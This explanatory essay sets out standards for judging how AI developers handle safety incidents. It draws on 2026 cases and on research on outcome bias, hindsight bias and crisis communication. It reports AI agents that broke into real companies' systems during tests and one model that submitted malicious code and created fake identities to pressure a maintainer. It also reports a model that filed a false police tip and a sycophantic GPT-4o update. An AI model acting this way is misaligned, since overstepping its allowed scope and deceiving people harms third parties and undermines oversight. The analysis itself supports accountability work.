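# How to evaluate an AI developer's handling of safety incidents

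## What a safety incident is and what handling one involves

A safety incident is an event in which an advanced AI system does damage, helps a person do damage, or gets past a restriction meant to prevent damage. How the developer handles an incident matters to people outside the company because many of their own decisions depend on whether it can notice trouble, stop it and learn from it. They usually have to judge this without the logs and internal messages, which the company holds.

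In spring 2026, Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, ran tests in which the models could reach the live internet. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches were all one issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic published an account on 30 July. Google told the three companies whose systems its Gemini model had entered and notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only on 18 September, after an inquiry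 from The Wall Street Journal.

Suppose that commentators praise one of these two companies and condemn the other. What should decide which of them responded better?

An evaluator can judge a developer's response to a safety incident by its outcome, the reaction to it or the process behind it. The outcome standard is based on the harm that followed or that the developer avoided. The reaction standard is based on how the press, users, investors or politicians received the response. The process standard is based on how the developer reached its decisions and carried them out, given what it could have known at the time. The three standards can lead to different judgments of a single announcement, since a company may decide carefully, do little harm and still get terrible press.

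### Incidents and near misses

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, use or failure caused harm or breached a limit meant to prevent harm. Some incidents involve misuse by a user. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to have Chinese state backing had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. Others come from a change to a product. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. Incidents can also occur when agents, AI systems that take actions such as running programs or filling in web forms, act outside their permitted scope. In one of the Google breaches, Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company and guessed a password belonging to a real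 company of the same name.

These cases need different first responses (closing accounts, restoring the old version, cutting a network connection), so a standard that suits one may suit another badly. Cybersecurity experts similarly complained that coverage of the summer's breaches lumped the cases together and hid technical differences that matter for regulation, according to The News International's *Anthropic AI breaches expose flaws in one-size-fits-all AI regulation* (2026).

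A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The false tip landed in spam and never reached the police, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). If it had got through, detectives might have spent time on an invented lead in a homicide case.

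An event can be both a safety incident and a near miss. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that during a test in July 2026, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. This was a safety incident because the model left the bounds of the exercise, and also a near miss because the attack failed and the harm did not occur.

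The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many policymakers use, defines incidents differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, so the GitHub attack was probably a hazard. This distinction suits a body that counts harms after the fact, but it is less suited to studying how developers respond. A developer that finds its agent on a stranger's server has to make its most important decisions before anybody knows whether harm will follow, and a definition that requires harm would exclude that period.

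### Prevention, handling and overall safety

Comment on an incident tends to merge three judgements: whether it should have happened, how the developer handled it, and whether the developer is safe overall. Reactions to Anthropic's July announcement included all three. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, addressed prevention when he told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that many in his field would see the breaches as "sloppy". Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, observed in the same article that Anthropic found the hacks because it had started looking for them, which bears on handling. The AI critic Gary Marcus judged the developer overall. He wrote in *Three reactions to Anthropics's latest apologia* that the supposed leaders in AI safety are "clearly in over their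 heads", and based this on a human error in setting up a test.

All three men could be right, because a company can make an inexcusable mistake, respond to it well, and still be one that nobody should trust with more powerful systems. Inferring one of these judgements from another takes an argument, and Marcus gives little in his post beyond the error itself.

Handling means everything the developer does about an incident, from the first warning sign to checking that the corrections work. The faulty test environment belongs to prevention, but the months before anyone noticed the breaches are harder to classify. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and the company found them in late July. That delay is best counted as part of handling, in the detection stage. Otherwise, a developer that never reads its logs would have no handling failures on its record, because it would not have found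 any incidents to handle.

A developer's overall safety involves far more than how it handles incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi weighs the company's governance, safety culture, lobbying and willingness to delay a model, and concludes that the verdict depends on which of these a reader cares about most and what the reader thinks would be sufficient. Published ratings of developers don't measure incident handling either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chip-maker Nvidia 75% on the criterion that a company has defined escalation procedures for incidents, based on passages in Nvidia's written framework about sharing information with authorities, rolling back models and running safety drills. This score is evidence that Nvidia has prepared for incidents, but it doesn't show whether the right person was told when one happened.

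### The stages of handling

Computer security has a standard sequence for handling incidents, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in 2012. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, summarises it as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. AI developers do not yet have an equivalent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and calls for standard playbooks for each role in the supply chain. The eight stages below adapt the NIST sequence, dividing it more finely where a developer owes something to people outside the company.

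Detection turns raw signals, such as logs, user complaints or a message from a supplier, into a specific suspicion. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six that had gone wrong, across three incidents. Escalation then brings the suspicion to people with the authority to stop the activity. Concerns about a release can be escalated in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's researchers voiced safety concerns.

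During deliberation, the developer considers the warning, the facts so far and a list of what nobody knows yet. It should then decide whether to stop, restrict or continue under watch, and give reasons. Containment puts that decision into effect by ending the harmful activity and limiting its spread, for instance by revoking stolen credentials or disconnecting machines. In a fast-moving incident, containment has to come first, and the developer then deliberates about when to switch things back on. Sometimes the activity ends without the developer containing it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said of the three Gemini breaches that "the model stopped", which suggests that no human ended the intrusions.

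Notification means using the best available list of who may have been harmed to issue warnings that let those parties protect themselves and let authorities act. Disclosure, or telling the public, is a separate step. Google carried out notification but did not tell the public until a newspaper asked.

Investigators use logs, model versions and staff members' memories to work out what happened and why. They can go well beyond the first explanation. For example, after the GitHub attack, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 many times from one point in the recorded test. The model launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. A fault in the test set-up alone is unlikely to produce so wide a gap, which suggests that something in the model also contributed.

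In disclosure, the developer publishes those findings, often in a post-incident report, leaving out whatever it must withhold for security or legal reasons. Disclosure is often slow and incomplete. Manifold, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. The true picture may well be worse, because the ledger cannot include incidents that nobody made public. One executive whom IT Brew interviewed thought 70 days was far too long, but said the right interval depends on the type of incident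 and on how long a company needs to fix the vulnerability.

Correction means changing software, training or rules to address the cause of the incident, and producing evidence that the change works. After the false police tip, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. That is the start of a correction, which is complete once someone has checked that the change works.

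In practice, responses return to earlier steps. An investigation may find new victims, who then need to be notified. One company's disclosure can also lead another to detect an incident. Anthropic, for example, began its review because OpenAI had announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### Response, reporting and information-sharing

Some of the confusion about what developers owe after an incident comes from people using "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) aims to distinguish them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

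The brief defines incident response as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it. It happens in real time, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead it. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. The information flows one way, a defined threshold triggers the report, and the duty to report generally comes from law or an agreement. Information-sharing is a continuous exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments. It needs no trigger, but it depends on trust that candour will not bring penalties.

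Handling includes notification, disclosure and correction as well as what the brief calls "incident response". Incident reporting is notification to government. The distinction matters when judging a developer, because a company can file every report on time and still respond badly. According to the brief, a duty to report also does not create the capacity to respond.

The Forum's advice on near misses deserves more caution. It holds that many near misses and early warning signs will fall below the threshold for formal reporting and generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad definitions would bury the serious cases. Volume is a real concern. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, more than any agency could study closely. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report,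 and the sharing agreement they signed in March 2025 has so far operated only among themselves, so no one else would learn of a near miss shared only through it. The Forum's arrangement is also one option among several. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical sectors and treats near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as design choices.

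The agreement's scope is narrow too. It covers flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. A misconfigured test environment at a supplier that four members shared does not clearly fit any of these categories.

### Who needs the judgement

Customers need to evaluate a developer's incident handling to decide whether to keep its agents connected to their systems, and on what contractual terms. Mondaq's legal alert *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* compares Anthropic's disclosure with OpenAI's. It calls the comparison helpful but warns that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Customers will care most about prompt notification, since a late warning leaves their passwords exposed.

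A regulator would use the judgement to decide whether to open an inquiry, demand a correction or tighten the rules for everyone. Investors have to price the risk that the next incident brings lawsuits or a halt to sales. This is now a practical matter for Anthropic, which has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before offering shares to the public. Employees see what happened to the last colleague who raised a warning, which outsiders rarely do, and use that to decide whether to raise the next one, take it outside the company or leave.

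This judgement helps the public decide whether to support new regulation. The Business Times reported that President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have resisted such regulation partly on the ground that AI companies should be capable of regulating themselves. How those companies behave after an incident is some of the best evidence voters have on whether that is true.

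## Judging the response by its outcome

Most people judge a response by its outcome first. If a developer's agents got into strangers' systems, the response looks good when nobody lost anything and bad when customers' records ended up for sale.

The argument for judging a response by its outcome starts from the premise that developers handle incidents to reduce harm. If an AI agent has copied a hospital's patient data, it doesn't help the hospital to learn that the developer's committee met promptly and kept good records.

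Results are also harder to fake than paperwork. A company can quickly write an escalation procedure and later tidy up its account of a decision, but it has much less control over what victims find in their own server logs. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) report the classic experiments on how results distort judgement. But they also write that an observer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Outsiders judging an AI developer are often in that position.

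Judging developers by results also gives them a reason to find out what works. AI developers have no settled procedure for handling incidents, so rewarding them for following a fixed list of steps could lock in the wrong ones. A developer held responsible for every additional victim will want to know whether to revoke credentials or disconnect machines first. However, experiments on accountability suggest that people who answer only for results sometimes make worse decisions than people who must explain their reasoning.

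### Outcome bias

This argument depends on people being able to infer from a result only what it shows about the response. Experiments suggest they are bad at this.

Outcome bias means rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey gave people everything the decision-maker knew, so that the result added no information about the decision. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of the people who have it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases,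 a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, and the seven who said no had still shown the bias.

Two of the later experiments come closer to the decision customers and regulators have to make about whether to trust the developer next time. In one, 29 students predicted physicians' future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions were slightly higher, by about 3.4 points, after a good result, even though other staff had carried out the procedure.

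The other experiment, with 111 students, found a more striking result. Each student imagined a partner choosing which deck to draw a card from, with both of them winning $20 if the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner tried the unknown deck first and then switched. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing partner had decided better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch, and the winning partner had switched after drawing a red one.

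The first experiment was tiny, but its result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike in the original experiment, few participants (44) said that the outcome should not count, and most of the rest thought it should. Even those 44 gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). So people may judge by outcomes because they believe they should, and many evaluators won't try to correct for luck.

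Neither study included people who were not told the outcome, so neither can show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. The studies also did not test professional investigators, who may be less biased. Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias.

### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias can operate even when everybody agrees on the odds. Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of the odds, so that once they know a result, they overestimate how foreseeable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic measurements of hindsight bias.

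Fischhoff gave students a short account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group estimated the chance of each ending without knowing what had happened. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as true. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Estimates for a British victory were 34% among students who weren't told an ending and 57% among those told that the British had won.

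Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average. Another 94 students guessed what people who did not know the ending had answered, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Anyone who asks what a developer should have seen coming faces a task close to this last one.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

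Log entries can gain importance in the same way. Anthropic's review picked out six test runs, about one in every 23,500. Anyone who starts from those six will see warning signs in them, but a reviewer without that knowledge would have had to find them among all the others. It is still fair to ask why nobody searched sooner. The answer should depend on how much work a search would have taken at the time and what reason the company had to do one.

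Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other, by Pinto in 2024, has a very similar title and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may share data and count as one failure. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. There is little doubt that it exists, but its size is too uncertain to justify using 10.8 points as a correction in an incident review.

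### Moral luck

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave reasons to doubt that letting results count when judging an action is always a mistake, in two 1976 papers both called "Moral Luck".

Nagel imagines a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. Most people blame him far more if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time to avoid killing the child than if no child appears and he has merely been careless. Yet he has no control over whether a child appears, and most people accept that they should blame someone only for what that person controls. When people still judge someone for something that depended on factors beyond that person's control, it is called moral luck.

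Williams considers a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. People would expect the driver to feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams calls agent-regret, and would think less of him if he shrugged off the death.

Chance matters in a similar way when an agent guesses a password and happens to get into a real company's system. The developer owes that company a warning, help and perhaps compensation. Another developer, whose equally careless agent guessed wrong, owes nobody any of this. But a customer deciding which of the two to trust next year should treat them alike if their responses were alike.

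So it can be reasonable to base blame and compensation on the harm done, even where predictions should not be based on it. Similarly, Baron and Hershey think it generally makes sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, partly because it is so hard to find out what those people knew.

### Lucky escapes

Good luck causes evaluators more trouble than bad luck, because people rarely investigate decisions that turned out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance had prevented failure. People rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but quite differently after a failure.

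In a second experiment, participants received data about past failures, and one group also received information about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option because the danger felt smaller to them. Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Dillon describing this attitude as "It worked, so let's do it again."

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) looked at threats such as hurricanes and found that whether a near miss makes people complacent depends largely on how they see it. They relax if they see a disaster that did not happen, but take precautions if they see one that almost happened. A developer can describe most near misses in either way. Anthropic could say that its model's false police tip landed in spam, or that only a spam filter kept the tip from detectives.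 A developer that has learned from the event will probably choose the second description.

Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, which suggests judging any harmless ending by what stopped the harm. The spam filter was not part of Anthropic's response, so Anthropic deserves no credit for where the tip ended up. If its staff had noticed the form and warned the police before anyone read it, the same harmless ending would count in its favour.

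### How much a harmless ending proves

Even an observer who is free of these biases should learn surprisingly little from one harmless incident. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that good handling avoids serious harm in 95% of incidents and poor handling avoids it in 85%. The observer starts undecided, with a 50% chance that the developer's handling is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

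| What the observer learns | Calculation (invented figures) | Chance that the handling is good |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless incident | (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.475 ÷ 0.900 | about 53% |
| One harmful incident | (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.025 ÷ 0.100 | 25% |
| Ten independent harmless incidents | 0.95¹⁰ ÷ (0.95¹⁰ + 0.85¹⁰) = 0.599 ÷ (0.599 + 0.197) | about 75% |

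A single harmless incident is very weak evidence of good handling, because developers with poor handling usually avoid serious harm too. A harmful incident is three times as likely under poor handling as under good handling, and it roughly cancels out the evidence from ten harmless ones. It is still far from proof of poor handling, because over ten incidents a developer with good handling has about a 40% chance of at least one that causes serious harm.

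The 75% figure assumes that the ten incidents are independent, meaning that, for a given quality of handling, how one ends has no bearing on how the others end. Incidents often aren't independent. If ten intrusions come through the same faulty test set-up and all prove harmless because the target machines happened to be empty, they amount to little more than one incident, and the observer should stay near 53%. It would be easy to overcount the breaches in Irregular's tests in this way, which the company described as all one issue. Developers also change their staff, models and procedures, so several harmless incidents last year may be weak evidence of how a company would respond now.

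Hidden harm is a bigger problem, because the example assumes that the observer hears about all harm. Suppose instead that developers with poor handling notice or admit only one in three of their harmful incidents, and that outsiders take the rest for harmless. Their visible rate of serious harm then falls from 15% to 5%, the same as for developers with good handling, and the observer can't use a clean record to tell the two groups apart. This weakens the claim that results are hard to fake. Victims may not read their logs, and those who know about a breach may keep quiet, so outsiders can easily mistake a concealed failure for a success.

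### Results that the response controls

An observer can remove some of the luck by looking only at results that the response could have changed. These include how long the developer took to contain the activity, how many more victims there were after the first warning, and whether the same kind of incident happened again, which is an important question about OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. The harm done before the first warning is a poor measure of the response, because an agent might copy a million records before any alarm could sound, and its developer might still handle the incident perfectly from then on.

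Fire departments make a similar distinction, according to *The incident metrics mirage*, a post by the incident-management consultancy Great Circle. Well-run departments set targets for how quickly the dispatcher alerts a crew, how quickly the crew leaves the station and how long the drive to the fire takes. They don't set a target for putting the fire out, because a burning warehouse takes longer than a burning dumpster however good the crew is. An AI developer could set targets for how quickly a warning reaches someone who can stop the activity and how quickly the developer contacts a victim it has identified. A target for how quickly it finds the root cause would make less sense.

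These measures can mislead too. A short time to containment shows nothing about the developer if the activity ended by itself, as Google's account suggests happened with its Gemini breaches. If containment time is measured from discovery, a company that took months to look, as Anthropic did, can appear to have responded within hours, so an evaluator also needs the time from the first breach. And if a developer has switched off the tests that went wrong, a month without a recurrence is no evidence that its fix works.

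### Why average recovery times mislead

Companies often summarise their incident handling with the mean time to recovery, the average time from the start of an incident to its end. Great Circle shows how this average can mislead, using the example of a company that has ten incidents in a month. Nine last about ten minutes each and one lasts six hours. The average is (9 × 10 + 360) ÷ 10 = 45 minutes, which is far from the length of any of them.

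The average is also bad at showing improvement. Suppose the company in this example halves its time on the nine short incidents. Its average falls only to 40.5 minutes. If the one long incident next month lasts twelve hours instead of six, the average rises to 76.5 minutes, and the company appears to have got much worse even though it handled nine incidents out of ten twice as fast. Great Circle cites simulations by Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, in which the average did not reliably show whether incident response was improving, even with a substantial amount of data. AI developers have published far fewer incidents than the simulations used, and some of those published incidents went on for months.

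The median, the middle value when incidents are in order of length, is less distorted by a few very long incidents. In the example, it is ten minutes, which gives no sign of the six-hour incident that may have done the damage. It is better to publish the median alongside a separate account of every long incident. Severity needs its own measure, because an hour in which an agent deletes a customer's files is worse than six hours in which a service runs slowly.

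Staff can meet a target for recovery time by closing incidents before they understand them, and a target for fewer incidents encourages them to stop declaring minor ones. Great Circle, which sells help with incident management, says that most companies see their incident count rise in the first months after they invest in it, because staff start to declare problems they used to fix quietly. The firm has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, so outsiders should check whether an AI developer has begun to look harder for incidents before they take a rising count as a sign that it is getting less safe.

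### Where the outcome standard is useful

The outcome standard works best on a long record of similar incidents, when somebody other than the developer counts the harm. Few AI developers have such a record yet. In the invented example, one harmful incident halved the observer's confidence in the developer. That drop is a good reason for a regulator to open an inquiry or a customer to ask for the logs, but it is too little to settle how well the developer handled the incident. Regulators should also look into some incidents that ended harmlessly, since otherwise they will learn only from the unlucky developers.

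Results can also show that a process is worse than it looks. A developer may escalate warnings quickly, deliberate carefully and publish frank reports, yet have the same failure again after announcing a fix. A single recurrence is stronger evidence against the developer than the original incident, because by then the developer knew about the danger and had time to act.

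## Judging the response by public reaction

Outsiders often cannot find out how much harm an incident did, but they can easily see how people took the news.

The best argument for judging a response by public reaction is that affected people may know things the developer doesn't. If an AI agent enters a company's systems, the company knows which of its files are sensitive and what has stopped working since. Users also notice faults that a developer's tests miss, as they did when the GPT-4o update made the model flatter them.

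Trust also matters in its own right. Developers ask hospitals, banks and governments to let AI agents work inside their systems. A response that leaves those customers unwilling to tell the developer about problems does damage, even if engineers fixed the original fault. Public pressure can also bring out facts or corrections that a company would not have offered. Google confirmed its three breaches only after a newspaper asked about them.

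### Reaction as evidence and as a verdict

These arguments mostly support using reactions as evidence. A complaint is evidence when it contains a claim someone can check. If a shop reports that an agent changed its prices overnight, the developer can check the agent's logs, and the report is equally useful however many people are angry about it.

Using public reaction as a verdict means judging the response by how much praise or anger it drew. This is much harder to defend, because a million people who have all read the same article have no more evidence than one person who has read it.

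Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that observers objected when Google said its model had "acted appropriately". They said that an AI system breaking into outside companies' networks was a serious breakdown in containment. An evaluator can weigh that argument without counting how many people made it. The argument is about prevention, so it shows little about how Google handled the breaches once it knew of them.

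A lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because the affected organisations may not know about the breach. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the activity, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

### How competing news changes the reaction

How strongly people react depends partly on what else is in the news. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) measured this using the US government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002.

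They begin with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people. American television news covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid. The second, about a year later, killed 278 people on the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims received no US government aid.

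Two cases prove little, and comparing the disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid. So Eisensee and Strömberg looked for things that change coverage without changing need. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. In their data, neither was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected.

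When the top three news items took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 3 points less likely to receive aid. These effects are sizeable, since the networks covered only about 10% of the disasters and 19% received aid. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 points less likely to receive aid than one at another time.

The chance of aid was about 8 percentage points lower when competing news was heaviest than when it was lightest. A tenfold rise in deaths raised the chance of aid by about 10 percentage points. A disaster that struck when news was heaviest therefore needed nearly six times as many deaths to have the same chance of aid as one that struck when news was lightest.

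Coverage mattered most in borderline cases. Across all disasters, it probably raised the chance of aid by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that the networks would cover only when there was little other news, the estimate was 68 percentage points. Its standard error was 25, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. An AI incident that does limited damage is probably a borderline story too.

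These results partly support the reaction standard, because they suggest that coverage gets officials to act. But they also mean that a developer can get a mild reaction because its incident came out in a busy news week. The figures come from television news and foreign aid, so they don't apply directly to AI incidents.

A smaller finding was that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. Journalists did not seem to tire of a subject that quickly. In the summer of 2026, news of Meta's breach came six days after Anthropic's announcement, and *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) presented Meta as the third major AI company to disclose such a hack within a few weeks. The same breach might have attracted less attention a year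 earlier, without similar disclosures just before it.

### How people assign blame

People also react to what they think caused an event. The communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs built his situational crisis communication theory on this idea. In *How Theory Informs Practice*, Coombs (2013) stresses that an organisation has to understand the crisis it is in for its communication to help.

The theory sorts crises by how responsible people think the organisation is. People blame it least when it looks like a victim, for example of a natural disaster or sabotage. They blame it somewhat more for an accident, and most for something it could have prevented. A history of similar crises or a poor reputation increases the blame. The more responsible people think the organisation is, the more it should apologise and offer compensation rather than explain that it meant no harm.

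On this theory, an explanation of the cause can change how people see the whole response. Meta's spokesperson attributed its breach to an error Irregular made in setting up the test, which makes it look like an accident at a supplier. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports a source's claim that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. A reader who believes that source will probably judge Meta more harshly, even though Meta's response is the same.

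Companies use the theory to protect their reputations. If the advice works, a company that follows it will get a milder reaction than one that handled the same incident in the same way but explained itself badly. A mild reaction would then partly reflect how well the company communicated.

### Whether candour pays

If evaluators penalized developers for being honest about incidents, developers would learn to hide them, so it matters whether the public rewards companies that report their own bad news. Researchers call reporting bad news about oneself first "stealing thunder". Lawyers do the same in court when they mention a damaging fact about their client before the other side can.

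*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from law, marketing and psychology in which people thought better of wrongdoers who confessed than of those exposed by others. In the paper's main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had taken money from a banned donor. Some students learned of the donation from an oversight committee, and others from the politician himself. In some versions he also explained why he was going public, or how his team had found the mistake.

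When the researchers pooled this experiment with five similar ones, both kinds of explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert. The benefit did not depend on the wrongdoer doing anything to repair the damage.

The students also rated, from 1 to 9, whether the politician had thought carefully about the morality of the case. They gave him 4.93 on average when he simply confessed and 6.28 when he added his reasons for confessing. They had only his word for those reasons, so a short explanation was enough to make his deliberation look better. This should worry anyone who judges developers by their announcements.

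Confessing doesn't always help. In the experiments in *Softening the blow* (2013), it considerably reduced the damage for companies with a poor reputation but made no difference for companies with a good one. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well everywhere.

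This research compares companies that confess with companies that somebody else exposes. It leaves out the possibility that nobody ever finds out, which is probably the one that tempts companies most. If *C* is the damage to a company's reputation from confessing, *E* the damage from exposure and *p* the chance of exposure, then silence is better for the company's reputation whenever *p* × *E* is less than *C*. Suppose confessing does 60% as much damage as exposure (an invented figure). A company that cares only about its reputation would then do better to stay silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 60%. So even if people in every experiment were kinder to companies that confess, silence could still be better for a company's reputation.

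According to *How to tell the crisis*, organisations often say nothing or hesitate to disclose fully because they fear social and legal consequences.

### The Google and Meta breaches

The breaches in Irregular's tests show that developers can be harmed by disclosing an incident as well as by having it exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' hacks, and The Irish Times reports that this prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that they pause development.

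Google learned in late July of Gemini's breaches, which dated from May, but faced no such demand for about seven weeks because the public did not know about them. An evaluator judging by public reaction would have found nothing wrong with Google's response during those weeks, but the same response drew criticism in September.

Google said it stayed silent because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected its mistake. Rediff reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The comparison is weak, because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to test its systems, and nothing suggests that these three companies had invited Gemini. Google also declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini, which makes it hard for outsiders to check that the model stopped when Google says it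 did.

Google did lose something when the incident became public. Sabin pointed out that it had been one of the only AI developers yet to disclose a breach of this kind. The full headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* adds that Google "kept it quiet for months", which is a little unfair because Google had known for about seven weeks. Someone who read only the headline could also miss that Google had notified the three companies and the authorities.

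Meta's case falls between a confession and an exposure. On 5 August, a spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Gold reports that The Information, a news outlet, had published the story first, including the claim that the model changed the other company's internal system. Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

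*Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, called Meta's statement "the latest in a series of disclosures" and did not mention The Information. Somebody who read only that story would probably think Meta had come forward on its own. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* likewise said Google had "disclosed" its breaches. If journalists credit companies with candour for merely confirming a leak, companies have less to gain from being candid.

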